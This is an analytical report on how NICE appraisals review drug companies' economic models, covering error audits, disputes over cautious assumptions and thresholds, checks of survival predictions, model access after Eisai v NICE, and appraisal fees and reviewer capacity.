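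NICE recommended all 43 medicines with a recorded ICER of £30,000 or less, but the way the researchers coded the documents makes this less informative. If the guidance gave a range, they used its lowest figure. If it gave no ICER but called the medicine a cost-effective use of NHS resources, they recorded it as good value at £20,000, so some medicines are in the low group because the committee had approved them.

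### How many models contain errors

A third of the groups' reports in the 100-appraisal study fixed at least one error. Trueman and Livings (2013), in *Technical Errors in Cost-Effectiveness Models*, had searched the guidance from 102 single technology appraisals and found a similar figure. In 39 of these (38%), the group had found a technical error and the committee had noted it. Nearly half of the 47 errors were in calculations. Others were in the model's logic or were numbers copied wrongly from another source.

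A later audit, *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models* (Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues, 2020), gives a much higher figure. It covered the public documents for all 41 single technology appraisals that NICE completed in 2017. Only two had no reported errors. Nineteen had between one and four, sixteen had between five and nine, and four had more than ten. Copying mistakes and logic errors each made up 29% of the total, and calculation errors 25%. Every model had gone through at least one type of validation, so the companies' checks had not caught all of these mistakes.

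| Audit | What the researchers counted | Appraisals with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Trueman and Livings | Errors the group found and the committee noted | 39 of 102 (38%) |
| Kaltenthaler and colleagues | Errors the group fixed in a re-run with its own ICER | 33 of 100 (33%) |
| Radeva and colleagues | Any technical error reported in NICE's public documents | 39 of 41 (95%) |

Radeva and colleagues counted every reported error, while the earlier researchers counted only those that reached the committee's guidance or had their own re-run of the model, so the jump to 95% does not mean that companies' models got worse. Trueman and Livings report that research on spreadsheets generally finds errors in about 90% of them, so 95% is not surprising for models this complicated.

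All three audits depend on what the groups found and wrote down. A group with a few weeks to examine a large spreadsheet will miss some mistakes, and a company's model will look worse if a careful group reviews it than if a careless group does. Trueman and Livings acknowledge that the true rate could be higher than the one they report.

#### Whether the errors mattered

In eight of the 41 appraisals from 2017, an error was notable enough to appear in the final guidance document. NICE recommended the medicine in all eight. Eight cases are too few to establish that errors rarely affect decisions, especially since most appraisals end in a recommendation anyway. If each medicine had a 72% chance of being recommended, the rate in the earlier study, NICE would recommend all eight about 7% of the time. A higher rate in 2017 would make that outcome more likely.

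The recommendations also came after the groups had found the errors, so they don't show what would have happened if nobody had checked. A company may have corrected its model or lowered its price in response, or the corrected ICER may still have been within the acceptable range. One of the 2017 audit's six authors worked for the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, although the finding that nearly all companies' models contain errors is unfavourable to the industry.

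The size of the errors is harder to establish than their number. Trueman and Livings could not isolate it because corrected models often contained other changes. Kaltenthaler and colleagues proposed that review groups list unequivocal errors in a separate section of their reports and show the ICER with only those errors corrected. The company could then check the corrections and agree on the correct starting ICER for its model before the two sides debated matters of judgement.

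The French committee that assesses the value for money of medicines grades each departure from its guidelines as minor if it barely affects the conclusion, important if it affects the conclusion substantially, and major if it invalidates part or all of the analysis. Toumi, Motrunich and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of health economics assessment reports for pharmaceuticals in France*, counted 243 departures in 19 reports. About 63% were minor and 33% important. Only 11 were major, but the committee rejected the entire analysis in seven of the 19 cases. Only four of the departures were programming errors, and none of these was major. Most of the major departures concerned how companies had presented their results or tested how uncertain those results were.

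France has no fixed threshold and uses these assessments in price negotiations, so its results do not show how often a problem would change a decision in England. They do show why counting errors can mislead, since a model with 15 copying mistakes may be more reliable than one with a single serious flaw.

### How often committees accept a company's approach

A more recent audit looks at how committees dealt with treatment sequences, the order in which patients take several medicines, in companies' models. In *Approaches to modeling treatment sequencing in practice*, Alshreef, Woodhouse and colleagues (2025) reviewed NICE appraisals published between January 2020 and March 2023 and found 24 that included such modelling. Eleven concerned autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis, where patients often try one medicine after another.

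Few trials follow patients through a whole sequence of medicines. In 11 of the 24 appraisals, the model assumed that a medicine's relative effectiveness did not depend on the severity of the disease or the medicine's place in the sequence. Review groups pointed out that this assumption favours longer sequences. In an invented example, 800 patients take three medicines in turn, and each medicine helps half of those who reach it, which leaves 100 patients who still need help. A model that assumes a new fourth medicine works equally well predicts that it will help 50 of them. If the medicine actually helps only one in five of these hard-to-treat patients, it helps 20, and the model has overstated its benefit by a factor of 2.5.

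Groups commonly complained that the companies' sequences oversimplified what happens in the NHS. In six appraisals, they reworked the base case or modelled additional sequences themselves. The committees' final positions were:

| Outcome for the company's approach to sequences | Appraisals |
|---|---|
| Accepted as submitted | 6 (25%) |
| Accepted after changes recommended by the group or committee | 16 (67%) |
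| Medicine not recommended | 2 (8%) |

In two of the six appraisals in the first row, the committee considered the group's revised base case alongside the company's, so it relied on the company's approach alone in only four. Counting which approach the committee relied on comes closer than counting citations to measuring whether the review changed the analysis, though it covers only one feature of the model. A committee could accept the sequences and still reject the survival projections or the price.

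In 17 appraisals, companies made at least some of the changes the groups had asked for, and NICE recommended the medicine in 15 of them. In the other seven, companies kept and defended their original approach, and NICE recommended all seven medicines. These numbers are too small to show that refusing to change helps a company. The companies that kept their approach may have had better evidence, or the disputed choices may have had little effect on their ICERs.

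Most of the authors worked for the drug company AbbVie or the consultancy Costello Medical, and one was at the University of York. Their interests therefore differ from those of the team behind the 100-appraisal study, but they also found that reviewers' criticisms often led to changes in the analysis. NICE still recommended 22 of the 24 medicines with modelled sequences (92%), close to the 94% rate among the other appraisals completed in that period.

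## Whether the reviewers are too cautious or too lenient

Companies complain that committees adopt the review groups' cautious assumptions too readily. Some academics complain that NICE is too lenient, because it approves medicines for patients even when its own reviewers found that treating those patients was poor value.

### What companies report

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug companies' trade body, asks companies for feedback after each appraisal. The ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025) covers 112 evaluations, or 54% of all those that finished between August 2022 and May 2025.

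In 78 of these appraisals, it was clear which ICER the committee had relied on. That ICER was closer to the review group's estimate than to the company's in 46 cases (59%), and the share rose from 55% in the financial year 2023/24 to 70% in 2024/25. Companies also gave details of the disputed assumptions in 21 appraisals. The committee preferred the review group's version of most assumptions in 13 of them and the company's version in three.

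The rise from 55% to 70% could be chance. If the 78 appraisals had split evenly between the two years, the rise would amount to about six appraisals, and a change at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. ABPI also notes that the incomplete data for 2025/26 look more balanced. In the earlier audit of appraisals from 2009 to 2014, committees preferred the group's figure alone in 27% of final decisions, but that audit counted ICERs differently, so it can't be used to extend the trend backwards.

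Companies are reporting on their own appraisals, and their answers are not always accurate. ABPI's sample contains more full recommendations and fewer restricted ones than NICE's records do. ABPI attributes this to companies describing some restricted approvals as full ones. Participation has also fallen (ABPI had feedback on 76% of concluded evaluations in August 2024). The later figures therefore depend more on which companies chose to respond, and companies that feel badly treated may be more likely to respond.

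Another gap in the sample could make the reviewers look more lenient than they are. About a fifth of NICE's appraisals end early without a recommendation, but ABPI began collecting data on these only in its latest round and has data on just one. If some companies gave up because they expected a refusal, the survey would miss them.

ABPI also has an interest in the result. Before the government raised the threshold, ABPI campaigned for the change in articles such as *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*. The survey may still be right, but nobody outside the industry has checked the companies' answers against the appraisal documents.

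### Counting uncertainty twice

ABPI's more specific charge is that committees penalise companies twice for the same uncertainty, once when they settle on an ICER and again if they state the highest ICER they would accept for that medicine. During the survey period, the usual range for this limit was £20,000 to £30,000. In 45 of 81 single technology appraisals, companies reported a limit at the lower end of that range or below it.

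ABPI uses "double counting" to mean that a committee responds to uncertain evidence with both cautious assumptions and a low limit. In an invented example, the company's assumptions give an ICER of £23,000 and more cautious ones give £28,000.

| | Limit of £30,000 | Limit of £25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's assumptions (£23,000) | Accept | Accept |
| Cautious assumptions (£28,000) | Accept | Refuse |

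The medicine passes if the committee is cautious in only one way, and fails if it is cautious in both.

Whether this is unfair depends on why the committee chose £28,000. If it thinks £28,000 is the most likely figure, the low limit is its only allowance for the chance that the figure is wrong. But if its best estimate was £25,500 and it moved to £28,000 to be safe, lowering the limit as well counts the uncertainty twice. The two kinds of caution can also address separate problems. For example, a committee might choose a pessimistic survival curve because the trial was short, and a low limit because the trial used an outdated comparator.

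Companies reported double counting in seven of the 35 appraisals for which the ABPI asked about it. Even if those 35 were a random sample, the true rate could be from about 8% to 37%. The companies also had to judge for themselves whether an assumption was unduly cautious or just less favourable than their own. They had an incentive to report double counting, but reported none in the other 28 appraisals.

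ABPI supports its argument with research it paid for. Taylor, Batteson and Critchlow (2025), in *NICE decision-making ICER threshold analysis*, estimated that the average limit fell from £27,065 in 2010–2015 to £24,427 in 2022–2024. They could assign a figure to only 219 of 529 decisions. For 98 of these, the guidance said the medicine met the end-of-life criteria but did not state a limit. The researchers assumed £27,000 for each, rather than the £50,000 that the old rules implied, to make the decisions comparable with those under the current rules. Without these 98, the average still fell, but the change in the pattern of limits was no longer statistically significant.

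ABPI also believes that NICE's committees differ in how they handle uncertainty, and it wants them to explain their limits more clearly. However, the consultants' abstract *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*, which covers 53 appraisals with final draft guidance between April 2025 and March 2026, concludes that committees routinely justified their limits, followed NICE's manual and were consistent with one another. This does not fully answer the charge, because a committee can follow the manual and still count an uncertainty twice.

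Uncertainty did not seem to decide the outcome in an older set of 29 cancer appraisals. Morrell, Wordsworth and colleagues (2018), in *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?*, found that decisions followed where the ICER fell relative to the threshold. NICE recommended 15 of the 19 medicines with the most uncertain evidence, at least for some patients, and 8 of the other 10. This does not rule out double counting, because the ICERs may already have included cautious assumptions.

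Refusals also became rarer in ABPI's own sample as committees moved toward the groups' estimates. NICE refused six of 45 medicines in 2023/24 and three of 47 in 2024/25. The numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that committees kept more medicines out of the NHS by agreeing with reviewers.

### The case that NICE is too generous

*Inside the 'Black Box' of Pharmaceuticalisation* (Abraham and Balendran, 2026) argues that NICE gives new medicines the benefit of the doubt. The two sociologists studied how dabigatran, rivaroxaban, apixaban and edoxaban largely replaced warfarin for preventing strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation. They read company submissions, review group reports and regulators' files, some of which they obtained through freedom of information requests. Between 2015 and 2019 they also interviewed 18 people, including seven members of or advisers to NICE's committees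 and review groups, and observed 13 meetings.

Their explanation relies on what they call the permissive principle. In earlier work, Abraham had used the term for drug regulators' tendency to allow a medicine on to the market when the evidence is uncertain, even though it does not meet their own standards of safety or effectiveness. In the new study, they apply the idea to cost-effectiveness and examine whether NICE recommends medicines that its own findings show to be poor value.

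Dabigatran is the study's clearest example. According to an estimate the study cites, warfarin keeps clotting, measured as INR in a blood test, within the target range for about 44% of UK patients. The review group concluded that warfarin was the most cost-effective treatment for these patients and that dabigatran was "not cost-effective for patients who can maintain adequate INR levels". NICE could have reserved dabigatran for patients whose clotting was poorly controlled on warfarin, which would have left the company with a much smaller market.

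The company disputed the group's conclusion, as did a clinical specialist advising the committee, who argued that dabigatran caused fewer strokes from bleeding in the brain than warfarin. The specialist had been an investigator on the company's trial and a paid consultant to the company, and had declared both interests. In March 2012 NICE recommended dabigatran for patients whose warfarin was well controlled as well as for the rest.

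Abraham and Balendran point out that the benefit came with added harm. In the company's trial, the higher dose of dabigatran led to 63 fewer strokes than warfarin, counting strokes from both clots and bleeding, but also to 63 more major bleeds in the stomach or gut, 38 of them life-threatening. The strokes and bleeds may not be equally harmful, because a stroke can disable someone for life, while many patients recover from a bleed in the gut. QALYs are designed to weigh such outcomes against each other, so the counts alone cannot show whether the committee was too generous.

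The committee also accepted a company's explanation in the edoxaban appraisal. Among trial patients with normal kidney function, those on edoxaban had more strokes from clots than those on warfarin, and the US regulator warned against using it in such patients. The company told NICE that random variation might explain the result, and the committee agreed. The committee's only clinical specialist had been nominated by the company and had financial links to it.

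Abraham and Balendran conclude that, by NICE's own analyses, three of the four medicines were less cost-effective than well-controlled warfarin. The evidence they quote is uneven. For dabigatran, they quote a direct finding by the review group. For edoxaban, they infer the conclusion from the medicine's higher price and NICE's view that it was only as effective as well-controlled warfarin. For rivaroxaban, they rely largely on the US regulator's doubts and the review group's concern that the trial patients were at higher risk than many patients in the UK. They also treat a review group's conclusion as NICE's finding, although the committee is free to disagree. If the committee had good reasons to disagree, NICE did not break its own standards.

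Their cost comparison depends on the disputed cost of monitoring warfarin. They calculate that in 2017 the new medicines cost at least 2.4 to 3 times as much as warfarin, including blood tests. This assumes that monitoring costs about £230 to £250 a year, close to the £242 that the rivaroxaban committee first adopted and later considered conservative. At the £580 a year in Bayer's revised model, four weeks of warfarin with monitoring would cost about £46, compared with about £52 for rivaroxaban.

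The researchers do not argue that the NHS should have withheld the medicines, and say a conflict of interest does not by itself imply misconduct. Their interviews and documents show how companies and specialists argued against restricting dabigatran, but cannot show that the specialists' financial ties changed the committee's decision.

Others have found that NICE now accepts weaker evidence. *NICE's new methods*, an academic critique, notes that NICE rejected the flu drug amantadine in 2003 and 2009 because there was too little proof that it worked, even though it appeared cost-effective. The current manual allows non-randomised studies as the main clinical evidence and encourages committees to tolerate more uncertainty about some innovative treatments. *An assessment of the maturity of cancer survival data* (Kang, Cairns and Latimer, 2025) analysed 301 cancer appraisals from 2011 to 2023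 and found that the share using highly immature survival data rose from 25.1% in the earlier period to 40.4% in the later one. The rise could be due to chance, but Kang and colleagues link it to regulators' efforts to approve promising medicines sooner.

### How the same appraisal can support both complaints

The rivaroxaban appraisal can support both complaints, because one concerns the figure the committee used and the other concerns its decision. The top of the committee's final range, £29,500, was almost exactly the review group's ICER, so ABPI could say the committee gave the group's caution great weight. Abraham and Balendran count the case as permissive because NICE recommended the medicine.

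A price cut can produce the same ambiguity. Suppose a medicine costs £30,000 more than its comparator. The company thinks the medicine gains one QALY, which gives an ICER of £30,000, but the group thinks it gains only 0.75, which gives £40,000. The company then cuts its price by £7,500 per patient, which brings the group's ICER down to £30,000, and the committee approves the medicine. The company can complain that the committee rejected its estimate and made it accept less money. An outsider who doesn't know about the discount sees an approval despite the group's estimate of £40,000, even though the lower price has fully met the group's objection.

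Such cases may be common, since NICE's chief executive told the UK Parliament in June 2026 that commercial negotiations outside NICE's processes often reach a cost-effective price.

NICE can also use cautious figures overall and still approve a medicine that is poor value for some patients. In another invented example, a new medicine costs £1,000 more per patient than warfarin. Half the patients have poorly controlled warfarin and gain 0.10 QALYs each, so their ICER is £10,000. The other half have well-controlled warfarin and gain 0.02, so theirs is £50,000. The average gain is 0.06 QALYs, which gives an overall ICER of about £16,700. A committee that adopted all the group's assumptions but considered only this average could justify approving the medicine for everyone, and would then pay far too much for half the patients.

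Restricting the medicine also has drawbacks, because doctors cannot be sure in advance whose warfarin will be well controlled. Many patients would have to try warfarin first, and some would have a stroke or a bleed while their doctors found out. The committee would have to weigh those harms against the savings, so its disagreement with the reviewers may be about what is practical in a clinic rather than about the ICER for either half.

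Reappraisals don't clearly show whether the reviewers are too cautious either. Kang and Cairns (2022) found that 87.5% of medicines reappraised after a period in the Cancer Drugs Fund went on to routine NHS funding. NICE's initial doubts may have been excessive, but the rate could also be high because NICE sends medicines to the fund only if they have a realistic chance of proving cost-effective, and because a company can lower its price at the reappraisal.

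### Checking predictions against later results

Later survival data can partly test whether the reviewers were right, but a committee's agreement with them doesn't show that they were. *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* describes an appraisal of pembrolizumab in which the committee found four survival models credible, with QALY gains from 0.50 to 1.07. It also notes that NICE rarely reviews old appraisals comprehensively outside the Cancer Drugs Fund, so most projections go unchecked.

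One check favours the companies. *A review and validation of overall survival extrapolation in health technology assessments* (2018) covers 11 appraisals of cancer immunotherapies, which help the immune system attack tumours. The review groups had rejected or changed the company's survival curve for the new medicine in ten of them. The paper compares the original curves with longer follow-up from the same trials, at a point about nine months after the original data ended.

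In the ten appraisals with survival data at the time of submission, the companies' survival curves underestimated the share of patients still alive by 1.9 percentage points on average. They were too pessimistic in seven cases and too optimistic in three. The review groups' curves were available for only five appraisals and were too pessimistic in all five, by an average of 2.7 points. These figures count against the idea that the companies exaggerated survival in these trials. They do not prove that the companies predicted better than the groups, because the two averages cover different sets of appraisals.

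Merck Sharp & Dohme, which makes one of the immunotherapies, paid for the study, and three of its employees co-wrote it. Nine months is also a short test for models that may project outcomes over decades. More importantly, the study checked only patients on the new medicine, so it did not test the predicted gain over the comparator.

Young, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are Cost-Effectiveness Model Predictions When Compared to Longer Follow-up Data?*, checked the predictions for both sets of patients in two appraisals of nivolumab for cancers of the stomach and oesophagus. The table gives average months of life in the first three years, with the gain calculated from the rounded figures.

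| Appraisal | Source of estimate | Chemotherapy alone | Nivolumab and chemotherapy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA865 | Company | 12.5 | 17.5 | 5.0 |
| TA865 | Review group | 12.3 | 17.6 | 5.3 |
| TA865 | Later trial data | 12.4 | 17.8 | 5.4 |
| TA857 | Company | 15.3 | 17.8 | 2.5 |
| TA857 | Review group | 15.2 | 17.7 | 2.5 |
| TA857 | Model the committee requested | 14.0 | 17.7 | 3.7 |
| TA857 | Later trial data | 13.9 | 17.6 | 3.7 |

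In TA865, the group predicted a larger benefit from nivolumab than the company did, and the group's prediction was closer to the later result. In TA857, both predicted survival on nivolumab almost perfectly but overestimated survival on chemotherapy, so they underestimated nivolumab's benefit by about a third. Checking only the nivolumab figures would have missed this error, which was corrected by the different model structure the committee requested. Two appraisals can't establish a general pattern, and two of the study's five authors worked for nivolumab's manufacturer.

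Both studies used later results from the companies' own trials, so they tested whether the models predicted survival among trial patients, but not whether NHS patients would do as well. NICE has begun to examine this with the Systemic Anti-Cancer Therapy dataset, which records cancer treatment in the NHS. *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access* (Claire, Adam and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 appraisals of medicines that had been in the Cancer Drugs Fund. NHS patients typically died sooner than trial patients and often spent less time on treatment.

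NICE's Decision Support Unit put the NHS results into the economic models, using methods from *Real-world evidence (RWE) at NICE* (Metry, Latimer and colleagues, 2025). The ICER rose by at least 20% in five of the 11 cases, and nearly tripled in one. It changed by less than 5% in four, sometimes because shorter treatment saved enough money to offset the shorter survival. It fell in two cases, by 22% in one. Claire and colleagues judged that the new ICERs would probably have influenced the committee in five appraisals.

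These results suggest that models based on trials can overstate the cost-effectiveness of new medicines, but they don't show how often this happens, because the unit looked for medicines whose NHS results seemed to differ from the trial results. The unit also had no NHS data on the comparators, so it assumed that each medicine's advantage over its comparator was the same as in the trial. If the advantage was smaller in the NHS, the true ICERs would be higher still.

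The trial follow-ups and the NHS data therefore support different conclusions but don't contradict each other. A company can predict its trial patients' survival accurately, or even too cautiously, and still overstate what the NHS will get for its money. A review group that criticised the survival curve in that case would be mistaken, though it would still be right to doubt the ICER.

A fairer test would use a random sample of past appraisals, including refusals, and check survival on both treatments at the same dates. Researchers could then re-run each model with the observed survival and see whether the company's or the review group's original ICER was closer to the new result. The sample should include refusals because excessive caution would do the most harm in those cases. But few NHS patients receive refused medicines, so the evidence would have to come from continuing trials or from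 other countries.

Abraham and Balendran cite an estimate by Naci and colleagues that 183 new medicines NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 gave patients 3.75 million QALYs, and that the NHS could have produced 5 million by spending the same money on other care. The estimate depends on how much health the NHS gets from its other spending, which is uncertain. If the estimate is right, NICE was too generous mainly because its threshold for how much the NHS should pay per QALY was too high, and more accurate reviews of companies' models would not have fixed that.

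## What the review depends on: access, independence, time and fairness

NICE's committee can apply any threshold sensibly only if someone has tested the ICER. To do this, the review group needs a working model, the data behind it, enough time and no stake in the result. NICE's rules and funding arrangements secure most of this. A 2008 court case established that companies are also entitled to test a model used against their products.

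### Access to the model and the data

The company has to supply a working model and its code. According to NICE's manual, the model must also have a field for each medicine in the treatment pathway where a user can enter any discount from 0% to 100%. Because the company doesn't know what discounts the NHS gets on other companies' medicines, it programs the calculation, and the review group checks the programming and enters the real discounts.

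A model can run without errors and still rest on selected data. The company's medical director, or an equivalent senior officer, must therefore sign a statement that the company has disclosed all the clinical trial data needed for the appraisal, including data held by associated companies anywhere in the world. The company must also let medicines regulators give NICE the trial data they hold, although NICE asks the regulators only if the company can't or won't provide the data in time.

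A company that left out an unfavourable trial would therefore risk NICE finding it in a regulator's files. This protection is weaker for other kinds of evidence. The signed statement concerns clinical trials, so it does not seem to cover a survey of doctors' opinions like the one behind the cenegermin model. For such evidence, NICE relies on the company's general duty to identify everything relevant.

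If a company refuses to cooperate, NICE can end the appraisal and tell the NHS that it is unable to make a recommendation. Local health bodies then have to decide for themselves whether to provide the medicine. The company can restart the process by agreeing to make a full submission. NICE can't sue the company for breach of contract, because the two have no contract. NICE's *Charging procedure* states that only NICE's published processes govern the relationship.

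Even a cooperative company may supply a model that the group can't repair. Kaltenthaler and colleagues list the main constraints on re-running a model as the available data, the model's structure and time. The group can then explain its objections without producing a new ICER, or NICE can ask the company for more work.

### What the public cannot see

NICE publishes the papers that the committee receives, but removes confidential information first. The most sensitive items are usually discounts, which an outsider could sometimes work out from other figures.

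In an invented example, the published papers give an ICER of £30,000 and a gain of 0.5 QALYs, so the new medicine adds £15,000 to the cost of treating each patient. They also show that the old medicine costs £8,000 and that other care costs £2,000 more with the new one. The NHS must therefore be paying £21,000 for the new medicine (£15,000 + £8,000 − £2,000). If the list price is £28,000, the secret discount is 25%.

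To prevent this, NICE can withhold the ICER and say only whether it is above or below the level at which the medicine may be good value. The QALY gain should still be public. NICE now considers this approach in every appraisal because confidential discounts on other medicines affect so many of them.

Access to confidential material depends on a person's role in the appraisal:

| | Company's unpublished trial data | Confidential discounts on other companies' medicines |
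|---|---|---|
| Committee and review group | Yes | Yes |
| Clinical and patient experts at the meeting | Yes | No |
| Company under appraisal | Yes | No |
| Public | No | No |

The group uses public prices for the results in its main report. It then repeats the key analyses with the real discounts in a confidential appendix for the committee.

Companies may not redact a study's methods, its critical appraisal, assumptions and clinical opinions that do not come from data, or trial results that are awaiting publication. They must give a reason for each redaction. If someone challenges a redaction, the company must defend it publicly with evidence, or NICE can treat the information as no longer confidential. Otherwise the owner of the data has the final say.

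Outsiders can therefore usually read what a company assumed and why the group objected, but they may not learn how much the objection changed the ICER. The researchers who audited 100 appraisals could measure this because NICE gave them unredacted reports.

### *Eisai v NICE*

In the case that reached the Court of Appeal in 2008, academics had built the model and a company wanted to test it, which reversed the usual roles.

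NICE had previously recommended a class of drugs for mild to moderately severe Alzheimer's disease, but its new guidance excluded patients with mild disease. Eisai, which held the UK licence for one of the drugs, Aricept, wanted to challenge the economic model behind the change. NICE had given the company a read-only copy, so Eisai could see the formulas and data but couldn't change an assumption and check the effect on the ICER.

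Eisai asked the courts to review the guidance. In August 2007 the High Court found for NICE on five of the six claims, according to BioCentury's *U.K. court favors Eisai in AD ruling* (2008). Eisai won the other claim, which concerned discrimination law. It appealed only over NICE's refusal to release the executable model.

Casemine's summary of the case, *Eisai Ltd, R (on the application of) v. National Institute for Health*, sets out the arguments. NICE said that companies could comment properly on a read-only copy and that checking the model's quality was NICE's job. It also said that it owed confidentiality to the academic institution that developed the model, and that disclosure would delay the appraisal by two to three months. Eisai replied that it could not verify the model without running it, and that NICE released companies' own models in executable form.

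The Court of Appeal agreed with Eisai. It found that the model was central to the appraisal, and that companies were at a significant disadvantage in challenging the model if they couldn't vary its assumptions. The judges found the confidentiality argument weak because the government had paid for the model and NICE had already shown companies the read-only copy under confidentiality agreements. They accepted that disclosure could cause extra work and delay, but thought NICE could limit both by setting conditions and deadlines.

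The court ordered NICE to give the executable model to everyone it had formally consulted and allow them 42 days to examine it and comment, as PharmaTimes reported in *NICE Aricept court ruling*. It did not find that the model was wrong, and it left the guidance in place. NICE also had to pay Eisai's costs for the appeal and 60% of the company's costs in the original case.

NICE's chief executive warned that the ruling would make some appraisals more complex and possibly longer. But after the House of Lords refused to hear an appeal, NICE accepted that it had to release executable models to consultees on request, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*. The legal digest LAG's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE* concludes more broadly that administrative difficulty should not usually outweigh fairness. *A model consultation* (Dedman and Brasted, 2009) discusses the case and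 a later challenge by the drug company Servier as guides to how public bodies should balance disclosure against confidentiality.

Under the current manual, NICE offers the executable model to registered organisations during consultation. They must agree in writing to run it only to test its reliability, to delete it once the final guidance is out, and not to publish it or use it to develop other models. If the model contains material that its owner won't share, NICE asks for a redacted version that still works.

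These conditions protect the model's owner but rule out some useful research, such as checking later whether a company's survival projections came true.

### Who pays and who chooses the reviewers

Companies pay NICE for the appraisal of their own medicines. DHSC proposed this in *NICE's technology appraisal*, arguing that NICE had to rely less on public money and would otherwise have to stop or scale back some of its work. Regulations from 2018 require NICE to recover its costs from the companies.

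NICE charged £186,100 for a single technology appraisal in both 2024/25 and 2025/26, or £46,525 for a small company, according to its *Costs*. The charge was £151,700 in 2023/24. Barham reports in *NICE to consult on inflation-busting fee increases* that NICE based the 23% rise on a review of its internal costs.

Pink Sheet's *As Appraisal Fees Loom, NICE Says No To Industry Calls For Reform* reported that when NICE first proposed the charge, critics asked whether it would affect the independence and credibility of appraisals. Several features reduce that risk. The charge is compulsory, and large companies pay it before the appraisal formally begins. A company pays the same amount whether NICE approves or refuses its product. NICE also rejects any terms that a company attaches to its payment.

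The company pays NICE rather than the review group, and for medicines the group's main funding comes from the NIHR. The charge seems to pay mostly for work other than the group's review, since NICE attributes 58% of its effort to the two committee meetings and the preparation for them, and only 7% to the stage that ends with the group's report.

The company doesn't choose its reviewers either. A review group gets the work if it has capacity and no conflict of interest on the topic, and NICE publishes the group's name at the start. The group can meet the company before the submission to discuss how the company plans to approach the question. This may prevent misunderstandings, but it also gives reviewers some contact with the company before they see the model.

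Few people have the skills for this work, so the same people can hold several roles. Warwick Evidence noted in its 2022/23 annual report that one of its researchers had joined a NICE appraisal committee. This is proper as long as members declare their interests, but it makes the committee and the review groups less separate than they look on an organisation chart.

PRIMA, a service that NICE's scientific advice department launched for companies, raised a more direct conflict. It reviews a company's economic model before the company submits it to NICE or a similar body. Pink Sheet's *UK’s NICE Aims To Knock Firms’ Health Economic Models Into Shape* describes the service and links to a warning from the ABPI about conflicts of interest and confidentiality. Early advice could help companies fix errors that would otherwise take up a review group's time. But NICE may look less impartial when it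 judges a medicine after helping the company improve its model.

Industry also submits far more comments than the reviewers when NICE consults on changes to its rules. In NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* on proposed changes to the manual in autumn 2025, companies and consultancies made 66% of the comments and trade bodies another 15%, while review groups and academic institutions made 6%. These shares reflect who had the time and motivation to comment, but they don't measure whose arguments NICE accepted.

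### Time, money and people

NICE decides on about 77 medicines a year, including refusals. If the eight teams with a documented recent role shared these decisions equally, each would review nine or ten. The teams also have other work. The University of Exeter's group, for example, reviews evidence for the UK National Screening Committee.

Delays in one year can overload the groups in the next. In its 2021/22 report, Warwick Evidence described a period of "recovery and catch up" as NICE restarted appraisals it had paused during the pandemic. The group receives £25,000 a year for training and capacity, a modest sum for maintaining a team of specialists.

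The charge to companies is separate from the price of a review. NICE's *Provision of EAC* (2023) gives one indication of that price. It is a notice for a £48,000 contract, lasting about two and a half months, to provide extra capacity for assessing clinical and economic evidence. A single contract can't establish the usual cost, particularly as the notice doesn't give the number of assessments covered.

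Reviewers have described the effects of short deadlines most fully for medical devices and digital products. Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), in *NICE's early value assessment*, draw on five rapid assessments by their group at Exeter. In an early value assessment, the group has seven weeks to draft its report and two more to finish it. To meet the deadline, it may search fewer sources, use a simpler model or cover a shorter period. It may also leave out the repeated runs with randomly drawn inputs that show how uncertain the result is.

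Lovell and colleagues accept some shortcuts but want clearer rules on when groups can take them. They also point out that asking experts for estimates in a structured way takes longer than the timetable usually allows. The group may then have to use a rougher guess for an input that strongly affects the ICER.

Companies face tight deadlines as well. In cost comparisons, they used to have five working days to answer the group's questions. According to NICE, almost all the industry respondents to an earlier consultation wanted ten, and said they couldn't meet the deadline with the number of questions they were getting. The current manual gives companies ten working days.

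NICE has tried to save time by reserving the full process for appraisals that need it. It can now make a low-risk decision outside a formal committee meeting, after considering how likely an error is and what its consequences would be. It also charges a company £9,305 for asking to change the timetable in the four months before the appraisal starts, because a late change can leave reviewers idle one month and overloaded the next.

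### Why companies build the models

Review groups have worked on single technology appraisals since 2005. In these appraisals, the company does most of the work that the independent team does in a multiple technology appraisal.

This saves time because the company knows its trials best and can start on the model long before NICE invites a submission. Once invited, it has 56 days to submit, compared with 84 in a multiple appraisal. The group can then spend its limited time on the weak points of an existing model rather than on building a new one.

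The single process also makes the company clearly responsible for showing that its medicine is good value. If important evidence is missing, the company has to find it or accept the consequences. When an independent team builds the model, the team has to fill the gap with its own assumption, which the company can then dispute.

Disagreements are also easier to trace than they were with the separate models in NICE's early appraisals, because the review group can change one line of the company's model and report the effect.

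The main argument against the change is that the company now chooses the model's structure. A group that can correct the inputs may still have to work with a structure it doesn't find credible, as happened in the cenegermin appraisal. Reviewers may also accept a questionable simplification because it is already in the model, when a team starting from scratch might never have considered it. If each company builds its own model, two medicines for the same disease can get different ICERs partly because their models differ.

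A clear burden of proof also matters only if committees enforce it. Charlton found that NICE had become more lenient about evidence between 1999 and 2018, and argued that this helped patients who benefit from new medicines at the expense of other NHS patients. If a committee accepts a weak case because better evidence isn't available, the company benefits from controlling the model without having to fully prove its case.

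A multiple appraisal can be cheaper per treatment than a single one. NICE's *Fees for technology appraisals and highly specialised technologies* lists a charge of £279,200 for a multiple appraisal of up to three treatments. For three, that is about £93,000 each, half the charge for a single appraisal. For one treatment, a multiple appraisal would cost 50% more than a single one. These charges may leave out much of the cost of the independent team's work, so the true saving is uncertain.

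Recent experience with medical devices shows what independent modelling requires. NICE says it asks device companies for information rather than a full submission because many are small and have little experience of economic appraisal. The review group normally builds the model. Lovell and colleagues counted nine early assessments that NICE published or updated in the year to September 2025. Only four included a new or adapted cost-effectiveness model. Two only outlined a possible model, two analysed costs, and one described costs and outcomes in words.

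Evidence on devices is often thinner than evidence on medicines, so the move to company models doesn't explain the whole difference. But an independent team can build a better model than the company only if it also has data, time and access to prices.

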